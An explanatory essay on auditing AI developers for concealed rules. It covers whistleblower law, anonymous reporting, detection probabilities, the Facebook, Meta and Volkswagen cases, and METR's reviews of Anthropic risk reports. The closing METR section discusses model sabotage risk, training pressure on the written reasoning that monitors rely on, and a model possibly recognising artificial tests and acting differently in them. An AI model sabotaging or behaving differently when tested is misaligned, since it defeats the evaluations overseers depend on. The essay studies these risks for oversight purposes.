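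The researchers deny leaking anything, and so does Greenblatt. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says he was told on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the researchers' open letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

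Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her the reason was her access to an executive's email, Financial Express reports. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she herself reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it did object to.

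Nobody has published evidence that would settle the dispute. Safety researchers can break confidentiality rules like anyone else, and a company may have legal reasons not to discuss individual staff. But OpenAI did not say publicly which disclosures broke which rule, so remaining staff could not tell what was forbidden. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable whichever side was right.

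An auditor with access could go further than the press by reading the policy in force that summer to see whether it covered these contacts, and the investigation file to see what the company believed when it acted. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees. If many of them used disappearing messages with approved outside contacts and kept their jobs, the company would need some other reason for these three dismissals.

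The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, a modest request that Mowshowitz quotes and calls a key early test. Anthropic had done roughly that in October, when it gave METR staff access and said employees should share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architecture. An audit contract should require the developer to send every employee a similar rule before the first interview.

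### What the law protects

An employee deciding whether to speak needs to know which listeners the law covers. The three main sets of rules differ considerably.

| | California | European Union | Proposed US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | All employees for legal violations; only staff responsible for certain safety risks for dangers that break no law | People with a professional connection to the company, including contractors and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
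| What | Violations of law, including SB 53, and catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and serious dangers |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection from retaliation since 2 August 2026 | Not passed |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so the example developer's exception, which skipped the promised tests, would break the law if the company were large enough to be covered. Any of the 40 people who know about the exception could then report it to the state's attorney general, or to a manager with authority over them, without having to claim that it would lead to a disaster.

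The protection is much narrower when a danger breaks no law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) then covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualified. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects to the exclusion of lawful federal activity, noting that lawful atomic tests in Nevada harmed people's health.

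The law also leaves journalists and outside auditors off its list of people to whom employees can make protected reports. A release engineer who tells the attorney general about the exception is legally protected, but one who tells the company's appointed auditor may be protected only by the audit contract. That contract should therefore forbid retaliation against anyone who speaks to the auditor and give employees the right to enforce that promise themselves.

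Covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

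Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any director whom a report accuses. Auditors should ask for those quarterly papers, which could show, for instance, that someone questioned untested releases in March and how the company responded. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could probably work out who sent an anonymous report, and that the law does not explicitly bar it from trying.

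European law protects whistleblowers' identities more strongly. Under *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), only authorised staff handling a report may learn who made it without that person's consent, and the same rule covers any information that would reveal their identity. The directive also protects people who help the whistleblower, and colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation. It protects whistleblowers who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

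The European Commission's AI Office opened its own reporting channel at the end of November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can anonymously submit reports in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Early users had no legal protection from retaliation until August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. The channel takes reports of breaches of the AI Act, so it might not cover a company's broken promise if the Act doesn't. EU countries apply the EU's whistleblower directive through their own laws, so the directive may also do little for an engineer employed in California.

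US federal law has no equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

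congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an unofficial summary, lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies, and a ban on contracts that waive these rights. That ban would address agreements like OpenAI's. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) show in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so insiders cannot yet rely on either.

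### Internal hotlines

Most employees who report a problem try their own company first. Outsiders have often found it hard to judge companies' policies on such reports. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that, of the seven developers it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI had done so after the reports about its exit agreements.

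*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzes more than a million reports that employees of publicly traded American companies made through a hotline provider. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them, which suggests that frequent reporting is not a sign of a badly run company. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the system was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over three years.

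The study does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. It included no companies without a hotline, and a company whose managers listen may both receive more reports and break fewer rules. Even so, an empty complaints log at the example developer should not reassure an auditor. Forty people there know of an exception that contradicts a public promise, so an empty log more likely means that they saw nothing wrong with it, did not know where to report it, or were afraid to.

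### Receiving a report without exposing its source

Some insiders will go straight to the auditor. Before the audit starts, the auditor should therefore give all staff a way to make contact that does not use company email, phones or accounts. A two-way anonymous inbox like the AI Office's is better than a postal address because it lets the auditor ask the source questions, and the answers to the first ones usually determine whether a report is usable.

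When a report arrives, the auditor should first find out whether anybody is in immediate danger. They should then suggest that the source get independent legal advice, and avoid urging them to copy files. A title, a date and a folder name are often enough to identify a document, and taking documents may expose the source to dismissal or a lawsuit. At most one or two members of the audit team should know who the source is, and the rest should work from a summary of the report.

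The summary needs care because details can identify people. Forty staff know that the example developer has an exception, but perhaps only five attended the meeting that renewed it, so a question about the meeting narrows the likely sources to those five. Quoting exact wording is riskier still, since a company can give each recipient a slightly different version of a memo and see which one leaks. File systems also record who opened a document and when, so an auditor who requests a memo the day after the source read it comes close to identifying the source.

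The auditor should therefore look for other evidence of the same fact. For the exception, the auditor can compare first-use dates with test dates for all 120 internal releases, a check that any competent auditor might make without a tip. Once the comparison reveals the six untested releases, the auditor has a reason to question the approvers, and the finding no longer depends on the source. If there is no other evidence, the source should decide whether to accept the risk, take the matter to a regulator or drop it. The source should also see any passage based on their report before publication, because they are best placed to notice details that could identify them.

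### Why auditors should not act on every report

Following up every tip immediately can deter the next person from reporting. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, 2019) shows this with a mathematical model of an investigator, a possible wrongdoer and a witness. The wrongdoer can't see what the witness tells the investigator, but can see whether the investigator intervenes. If the investigator intervenes only after a report, any intervention reveals that the witness talked. The wrongdoer can then threaten to punish the witness after any intervention, so the witness stays quiet and the investigator may conclude that nothing is wrong.

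Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose that the investigator respond less predictably, sometimes intervening without a report and sometimes holding back after one. If an auditor opens a team's waiver files only when somebody reports that team, an engineer who speaks up raises the chance of an inspection, and of punishment by the manager, from zero to 100%. If the auditor instead inspects 30% of teams each quarter by lottery, and 80% of reported teams, speaking up raises the chance from 30% to 80%, which halves the force of the manager's threat. The threat is also harder to maintain, because the manager must punish loyal staff whenever the lottery picks their team or else let the threat lapse.

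If somebody reports one team in ten in a quarter, and the auditor inspects 80% of reported teams and 30% of the others, the auditor will inspect 35% of all teams (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3). Only about 23% of those inspections will involve a report, so a manager who sees the auditor arrive has no good reason to assume that anyone talked.

The drawback is that one report in five waits, and the auditor spends time on teams nobody has complained about. Reports of imminent danger should not be left to chance. But a delay of a few weeks does little harm when a report concerns a standing exception that has lasted months, provided the auditor uses the time to widen the next routine request.

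Field evidence supports the idea that workers report more misconduct when they can plausibly deny having reported it. Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone for *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023). For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a complaint on file did not prove that the worker had made one. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% and of sexual harassment by 271%, compared with ordinary questioning. Factory harassment differs from violations of AI testing rules, but workers in both settings have to weigh what their manager could learn from their answers.

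An auditor could use the same method at the example developer. Suppose all 100 release staff answer an online question about whether they know of a release that skipped its tests, and the software changes 20% of the "no" answers to "yes" at random. The auditor would expect about 20 recorded yeses if nobody knew of such a release, and about 36 if the 20 candid people said yes. Chance alone would produce a count that high less than one time in a thousand. Subtracting 20 from 36 and dividing by 0.8 gives an estimate of 20 people who know. The auditor learns that a release probably skipped its tests, but neither the auditor nor anyone who later obtains the file can tell who reported it.

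### Mistaken and false reports

Some reports will be wrong, usually because insiders also see only part of the company. One of the 60 release staff who have never heard of the exception might notice a model in use without a test report and conclude that a colleague broke the rules. If another team had tested the model under a different name, the auditor should explain this to the person who reported it, close the matter and record no fault on either side. European law similarly protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, even if it turns out to be untrue, and requires penalties for those who knowingly report falsehoods.

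Second-hand reports are also worth considering. Welch and Stubben wrote in Harvard Business Review in 2020 that companies confirmed them more often than first-hand ones. This may be because people who only heard about a problem wait until they are fairly sure before reporting it. Auditors can ask where a rumour started, even though they can't publish it.

A bad motive doesn't make a report false. A recently dismissed employee may want revenge and still give the correct title of an internal memo. The auditor should check for what they would expect to find if the report were true, such as a ticket, a date or an untested model, and do the same with reports from people they like. If a detail is wrong, the auditor should ask the source again before dismissing the rest.

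People accused in a whistleblower report also need protection, particularly when they can't know who accused them. Before publishing an allegation, the auditor should tell them its substance, give them time to answer, and check any records they point to. The manager who approved the six untested releases may have been following an instruction from above, in which case naming that manager on one engineer's word would punish the wrong person.

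## When an audit finds a concealed rule and when it misses one

The same audit can succeed at one company and fail at another, because some rules are easier to find than others. A competent auditor would probably come across a memo that 40 people use, but a far more thorough search could miss a spoken agreement between three managers. To judge how much confidence a clean result justifies, the auditor has to consider what kind of rule the audit could have missed.

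### Five conditions

The more people who know about a rule, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. At the example developer, 40 people know about the exception that lets release teams skip the promised tests. If only four knew, and each had a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of a report would be about 8%. Sometimes everyone has forgotten a rule, so interviews can't uncover it. The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts, described a 2021 case in which the company accused a user of breaking a rule, then found that for three years it had lost track of an exception that clearly allowed the post.

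An auditor can search for a written rule and quote it. Thirty documents in the example developer's archive mention the exception, so a good search could find one. If managers had agreed to the exception only in conversation, the auditor might still infer it from the approvals, but the company could more easily claim that the six untested releases were mistakes.

People who conceal a rule can edit their own files, but using the rule often leaves traces in records they don't control. Comparing the example developer's computing logs with the test dates would reveal the six untested releases even if all 40 people kept quiet and somebody had deleted the memo.

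Whether an audit finds a concealed rule also depends on whether the people who know about the rule realise that it contradicts a public statement. An engineer who has used the exception but never read the published framework may think the exception is ordinary paperwork. That engineer would probably answer an auditor's question honestly, but would see no reason to contact a whistleblower hotline.

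Finally, an auditor who can name the rule gets better answers. The example developer could truthfully say that it has no "exceptions policy", but it could not truthfully deny having the memo if an auditor asked for it by title.

| Condition | The example developer's exception | A rule that would be much harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| People who know | 40 release staff | Three managers |
| Written form | A memo, and 30 documents that mention it | A spoken agreement |
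| Records outside the concealers' control | Computing logs for all 120 models | None, because the team runs its own servers |
| Awareness of the contradiction | Probably some of the 40 | None of the three has read the framework closely |
| A name to ask for | Yes, once somebody mentions the memo | None |

One favourable condition can be enough for an audit to find a concealed rule, provided the audit uses it. For example, the computing logs don't help an auditor whose contract covers only public products.

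### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that a company can't hide bad news from outsiders by staying silent if it can't lie and everyone knows it has the information.

Suppose ten developers have each measured how often their staff follow the testing rule, and the results run from 100% down to 55% in steps of five points. Readers know that each developer has a figure, but not what it is. If all ten stay silent, readers will assume the average, 77.5%, for each, so the five developers with higher figures gain by publishing. Once they do, readers can infer that the remaining five average 65%, so the developers with 75% and 70% publish too. This continues until only the developer with 55% has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can infer its result from its silence.

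Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails when outsiders aren't sure the company has the information. Suppose there are ten more developers whose compliance is spread over the same range but who have never measured it. They have nothing to publish, and readers can't tell them apart from companies that are hiding a bad figure. The companies with 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% can now all stay silent, because readers see 14 silent companies and assume each has the group's average of about 73%, which is higher than the true figure for any of the four.

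Dye's argument usually applies to concealed rules. Outsiders don't know whether the example developer has an exception, and a developer without one would be just as silent. If outsiders thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of a concealed rule, the developer's silence should leave their estimate at 20%.

An auditor can learn more from a refusal by asking a specific question, such as whether anyone used a model before its tests had finished, and requiring a signed answer. The auditor should not ask for test methods or model names, which would give the developer a legitimate reason to refuse. A developer that has checked its records and found no such cases has little reason not to sign, so a refusal is evidence of a concealed rule. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a concealed rule allowing such use, and half of those refuse to sign because they fear the penalty for a false statement.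 Suppose 4 of the other 80 also refuse, perhaps on legal advice. Then 10 of the 14 developers that refuse, or about 71%, have a concealed rule.

Some companies will sign a false answer, but a regulator can punish a false statement more easily than an omission. The auditor can also ask the company to circulate the signed answer to its release staff. The 40 people who know about the exception would then see that the answer contradicts it, even if they had never read the framework.

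### Whether one of 40 people will report it

If each of the 40 has an independent 2% chance of reporting the exception within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. If each has a 0.5% chance, it falls to about 18%. It would also be about 18% if only ten of the 40 saw anything wrong with the exception and each of those ten had a 2% chance of reporting it.

There is little evidence about how likely an insider is to expose a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated this from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, faulty forensic science at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and used this to calculate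 the yearly chance that any one person who knew the secret would expose it. That chance was about 4 in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI. At those rates, a secret shared by 40 people would have between a 0.02% and a 1% chance of leaking each year.

Grimes deliberately used low rates to show that even very discreet people could not keep a huge conspiracy secret. The PRISM estimate assumes that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew. If only 40 had known, the same method would put each person's chance of leaking at about 0.3% a year and the group's at 12%.

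Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that these headcounts were guesswork, that three cases were too few, and that Grimes had no data on secrets that never came out. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that when conspirators died or left, the formula let the total chance of exposure fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes accepted the point and handled changing numbers of conspirators differently in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The error does not affect estimates for a group of constant size, but the objections about data do, so the 2% and 0.5% figures are only illustrations.

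Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that we can't tell from exposed cases how often secrets come out, because nobody can count the secrets still being kept. Hagen adds that many schemes need only temporary secrecy, and that people often don't believe a leak. Likewise, in an audit, the exception has served its purpose once a release goes ahead, and a report may never reach anyone who acts on it. In the FBI case, the chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal became public. An auditor should therefore treat 55% as the chance that somebody reports the exception to someone, and expect a lower chance of hearing about it.

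The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently, which colleagues rarely do. They share a manager, hear the same stories about what happened to the last person who complained, and often ask one another whether something is worth reporting. Suppose half of all companies have a climate in which nobody reports anything, and in the other half each person has a 4% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 2%, but the probability that someone reports the exception falls from 55% to about 40%. If people are willing to report at only a quarter of companies, and each person there has an 8% chance of doing so, the probability falls to 24%.

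Waiting also helps less than the simple formula suggests. With independent 2% chances, the probability of a report within three years is 91%. But if half of companies are silent, a year without a report makes it more likely that this company is one of them, and the probability of a report falls from 40% in the first year to about 13% in the second.

What each person would lose or gain by speaking up may be a better guide than a universal rate of disclosure. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility": people should expect a secret to come out when insiders have little to lose and much to gain by talking. An engineer with valuable shares and no legal protection has good reason to stay quiet about a paperwork exception, even if they would report a plan to release a dangerous weapon design.

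### What a clean audit proves

How much a clean audit lowers the probability of a concealed rule depends on the audit's catch rate, the share of such rules it would find. If 20 of every 100 similar developers have a concealed rule, an audit with a 60% catch rate would find 12 and miss eight. The 80 developers with nothing to find would also get clean results, so eight of the 88 clean results would be wrong, or about 9%. An audit with a 10% catch rate would miss 18, and 18 of its 98 clean results would be wrong, or about 18%, which is barely below the original 20%.

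| Chance of a concealed rule before the audit | After a clean audit that catches 10% | After one that catches 60% | After one that catches 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 47% | 29% | 4% |

The auditor's starting estimate of the chance that a developer has a concealed rule matters as much as the audit. For a developer that has already misled the public once, 50% might be reasonable, and even a good audit that finds nothing would still leave a 29% chance.

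Few auditors know their own catch rate, but they could estimate it. The developer's internal auditors could list ten past exceptions without showing the list to the outside team. If the outsiders find six of them, the catch rate is about 60%, although with only ten cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The rate is probably lower for rules that somebody is trying to conceal, so auditors should treat the result as an upper limit.

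A second audit helps only if it could find what the first one missed. Suppose the estimated chance of a concealed rule is 20%, and two independent audits would each catch such a rule 60% of the time. If neither finds one, the estimate falls to 9% after the first audit and 4% after the second. If both teams relied on the same incomplete list of releases from the developer, the estimate would stay near 9% after the second audit.

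Auditors can weigh an empty whistleblower inbox in the same way. If a concealed rule has a 55% chance of producing a report within a year, a year without one lowers the estimated probability that such a rule exists from 20% to 10%. If the chance of a report is 18%, the estimate falls only to 17%.

### Facebook's cross-check programme

Facebook's cross-check programme protected well-known users from mistaken removals. When the company flagged a listed user's post as breaking the rules, it left the post up while staff reviewed it again, whereas it usually removed an ordinary user's post at once.

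Facebook did not mention the programme in 2021 when it asked the Oversight Board to review its suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. According to the Board, the company brought it up only when asked whether Trump's page or account had gone through ordinary moderation. Facebook said that it sent some posts for additional review but did not disclose that some of them never received that review and stayed up. The Board later asked for the programme's error rates, but Facebook declined, saying its measuring systems were not designed for the "small number of decisions" involved.

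In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents from former employee Frances Haugen, that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook then admitted that it should not have used the phrase "small number of decisions". The Board acknowledged that it had never directly asked how large the programme was. Facebook had answered 130 of the Board's 156 questions about its early cases, but that high response rate could not make up for a question the Board had not asked.

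Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, also denied "whitelisting", which it defined as exempting certain accounts or pages from enforcement of its rules. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022) recounts that the Board followed up with 74 questions. Meta answered 58 fully, 11 partly and five not at all, and took months over some of them. During this process Meta disclosed a separate system of "technical corrections", which automatically blocked enforcement of particular rules against particular accounts about a thousand times a day. Meta said these prevented mistakes, but the disclosure is hard to reconcile with its earlier denial.

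Perhaps few people at Meta understood the whole system. Meta said that different teams could apply different corrections to the same account, and that some accounts had inadvertently escaped many kinds of enforcement as a result. An auditor might have interviewed dozens of honest employees who each knew about only one list. But some staff saw the problem, since an internal document called the whitelisting "not publicly defensible". Updates to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Clegg, 2021) indicate that Meta later reduced the number of employees who could add users to the lists and introduced criteria and annual reviews.

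Meta still refused to tell the Board who was on the main list, citing privacy law. After almost five months it supplied limited data without names, and the Board said this had impaired its oversight.

### Meta's chatbot standards

Many people knew about the Meta standards that permitted romantic conversations with children, because staff and contractors worked from them. According to a Reuters story carried by Global News, the company's chief ethicist was among those who approved the standards. Approval at that level may have made the rules look legitimate to anyone who had doubts.

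Common Dreams reported that the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action had issued an advisory about the chatbot's potential harms to children four months before the Reuters story. Outsiders can show how a chatbot behaves by talking to it, but they can't tell whether a bad reply is a malfunction or something the company has permitted. The leaked document settled that question and let Reuters ask about specific passages, which Meta removed within weeks. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Senator Hawley (2025) complained that the company had retracted content only after it came to light, and told the company to preserve all relevant records.

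### Volkswagen's emissions software

At Volkswagen, outsiders found the evidence without help from insiders. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Two Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides than US law allowed, and one exceeded the limit by up to 35 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. The company had installed software that recognised laboratory test conditions and fully turned on the emissions controls only during those tests.

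The engineers who knew about Volkswagen's software also knew it was a problem. According to the statement of facts that the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, some objected in 2006, and a supervisor told them in effect not to get caught. Staff called the software names such as "acoustics function", so a search of the company's files for "cheating" would have missed documents that used only those names.

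After the results came out in spring 2014, Volkswagen gave American regulators misleading technical explanations for more than a year. The regulators knew the company could explain the difference between the road and laboratory results, and refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it did. Staying silent therefore hurt the company, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires. In August 2015 an employee told California's regulator about the software against supervisors' instructions, and the company formally admitted it in September. Staff deleted thousands of documents around this time but had no way to delete the road measurements.

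| Case | Who knew | What was written | Who exposed it | What an auditor would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-check | Many teams, each with partial knowledge | User lists and critical internal reviews | A former employee, through the press | A direct question about how many users it covered |
| Chatbot standards | Legal, policy and engineering staff, and contractors | More than 200 pages of guidance | A leak to Reuters | The guidance contractors worked from |
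| Emissions software | Engineers and their supervisors | Software, and documents that used harmless names | Outside testers, then regulators | A test that the software didn't recognise |

Outside testing worked at Volkswagen because the concealed rule changed what the cars did on public roads. The example developer's exception affects only models inside the company, so tests of its public products could miss it. The computing logs are the closest substitute for the road test, but an auditor needs the company's permission or a legal power to read them.

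### Who exposes corporate fraud

These three cases fit a broader pattern. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. No single group exposed more than a fifth of them. In a 2007 draft, the shares were 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators and 14% for the media. People with an explicit duty to find fraud uncovered 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts, and slightly more than half afterwards.

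Dyck and colleagues conclude in the published version of their paper that detecting fraud "takes a village", and that access to information and incentives help explain who finds it. They found that reputation was generally a weak motive and that money worked better. The chance to earn a reward for exposing fraud against the government affected detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits.

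An auditor of an AI developer should therefore expect other people to hold many of the best leads. Before the first interview, the auditor can collect press reports, complaints from users and advocacy groups, and questions from regulators, then ask the company what it did about each one. ParentsTogether Action's advisory would have been a good reason to ask Meta what its contractors' guidance allowed in conversations with children.

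The study could count only frauds that somebody had exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the rest by looking at former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which came under closer scrutiny after the firm collapsed. If those clients were no more dishonest than other companies, the extra frauds found among them show how many normally stay hidden. The paper estimates that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The method gives a minimum for the hidden share, so the true detection rate may be lower.

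These rates don't carry over directly to AI developers, because securities fraud is a crime whose victims can sue, while an unpublished exception to a testing rule may break no law. They do suggest that a clean public record should give little comfort. If 10 of 100 companies commit fraud and three or four of them get caught, 6% or 7% of the companies with no known fraud are committing it.

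## Checking a developer's own report on a safety decision

Some AI developers now publish reports defending a decision to release a model or keep using it. In them, the company argues that the model poses little risk and describes the tests and safeguards behind that judgment. A concealed rule that lets staff skip tests can undermine such a report even if every result in it is genuine, because readers will assume that staff ran all the tests the company promises.

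An auditor checks whether the report's claims are true and support its conclusion. The auditor also has to find out whether the report gives the real reasons for the decision, since managers may have set a launch date first and asked for a justification afterwards.

### Turning a report into a list of claims

Suppose the example developer, which let staff use 6 of 120 models untested, publishes a report on its newest model. The developer says the risk from internal use is low because it tests every model before staff use it, the new model succeeded in only 2 of 50 attempts at a dangerous task (4%, against a limit of 10%), and no employee raised a concern. It adds that managers approved the release based on these results. The auditor should start by listing each claim and what supports it.

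| Claim | What the company offers | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff test every model before internal use | Its word | Compare first-use dates with test dates for all 120 releases |
| The model succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts | A test report | Recount from the raw outputs, or rerun the test |
| No employee raised a concern | Its word | Interview release staff privately |
| Managers relied on these results | Its word | Compare the date of approval with the date the results arrived |

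Three of the four claims rest only on the company's attestation, and the dates show that the first of these is false. Staff did test the new model, so the false claim does not mean the model is dangerous. But it gives the auditor a reason to doubt the other two.

Next, the auditor recomputes whatever they can. Suppose the raw outputs show that four of the 50 attempts crashed and the company counted them as failures. Leaving them out gives 2 of 46, or 4.3%, which is still well under the limit. But if all four would have succeeded without the crash, the rate would be 6 of 50, or 12%, which is over it. Someone has to rerun the four attempts before anyone can rely on the published 4%.

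An auditor can use computer logs to check how many attempts the engineers ran, but needs to ask the release staff whether anyone objected, because the logs cannot confirm that nobody did.

The auditor should then ask each person who approved the release what result would have made them refuse. It is best to ask them separately, in writing, and before they know what the auditor has found. If all of them name the 10% limit, they will find it hard to dismiss a possible 12%. If one admits that the launch would have gone ahead anyway, the tests were not the basis of the decision. METR made a similar suggestion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that Anthropic spell out which evidence was critical enough to change its conclusion.

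### METR's first two reviews of Anthropic

METR has published three detailed reviews of this kind. The first two were about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The third was about whether a model could automate scientific research.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
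| Period of work | 20 August to 28 October | 11 February to 4 March | 6 March to 27 April |
| Main non-public evidence | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample test data, checklist answers, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Staff survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, an internal critique, some monitoring results |
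| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed that the risk was very low | Agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" | Agreed that the risk was very low, but not on the company's evidence |
| Anthropic's control over the text | Review before publication; it changed nothing | General veto, unused; METR reworded one minor point | General veto, unused; no redactions |

In the first review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions and then pressed it on five subjects. One was whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which reviewers use as evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. METR's request for details led the company to look again, find that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revise parts of its report. Nothing suggests that anyone lied, but the company had first answered without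 checking thoroughly.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. This is a good procedure, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the company's, although a single interview could easily miss a problem. At the example developer, one interview with a randomly chosen member of the release teams would have only a 20% chance of reaching someone who knew about the exception and would mention it.

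METR could not check some claims. For example, Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth in computing between models, but METR could not directly verify the figures.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic answered questions in a shared chat channel, sometimes over several rounds, and METR dropped or downgraded several objections as a result. In one exchange, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment in its report had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report. An auditor should react the same way when a company's correction of its own report favours the company.

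METR's main objection was that Claude might recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them, which would weaken the evidence that it had no dangerous goals. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR published reviews of both versions. METR expected the company to update the public text to match the revision. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which objections the company had answered. METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

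### The missing answer in the May 2026 review

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

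Anthropic reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", but three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In correspondence, however, it told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted that person as a "no" because the person "was clearly answering something different".

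METR called this a significant issue in how Anthropic had presented its evidence. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR had written in March that all five changed their answers to negative ones, so one outside review had already failed to catch the mistake. In May, METR still saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

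One missing answer in 16 would not have changed the overall result. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises more serious problems with the survey. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%, so a unanimous result could conceal a lot of worry.

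Following up only the alarming answers creates a bias too. Suppose 20 of 100 employees believe that a model has crossed a threshold, and a quarter of all employees misread the question and tick the opposite box. Then 15 of the 20 tick "crossed", along with 20 of the other 80. If the company speaks only to those 35, it will correct the 20 mistakes but miss the five people who ticked "not crossed" by accident, so it will report 15 instead of 20. Following up a random sample of both groups would reveal mistakes in each direction.

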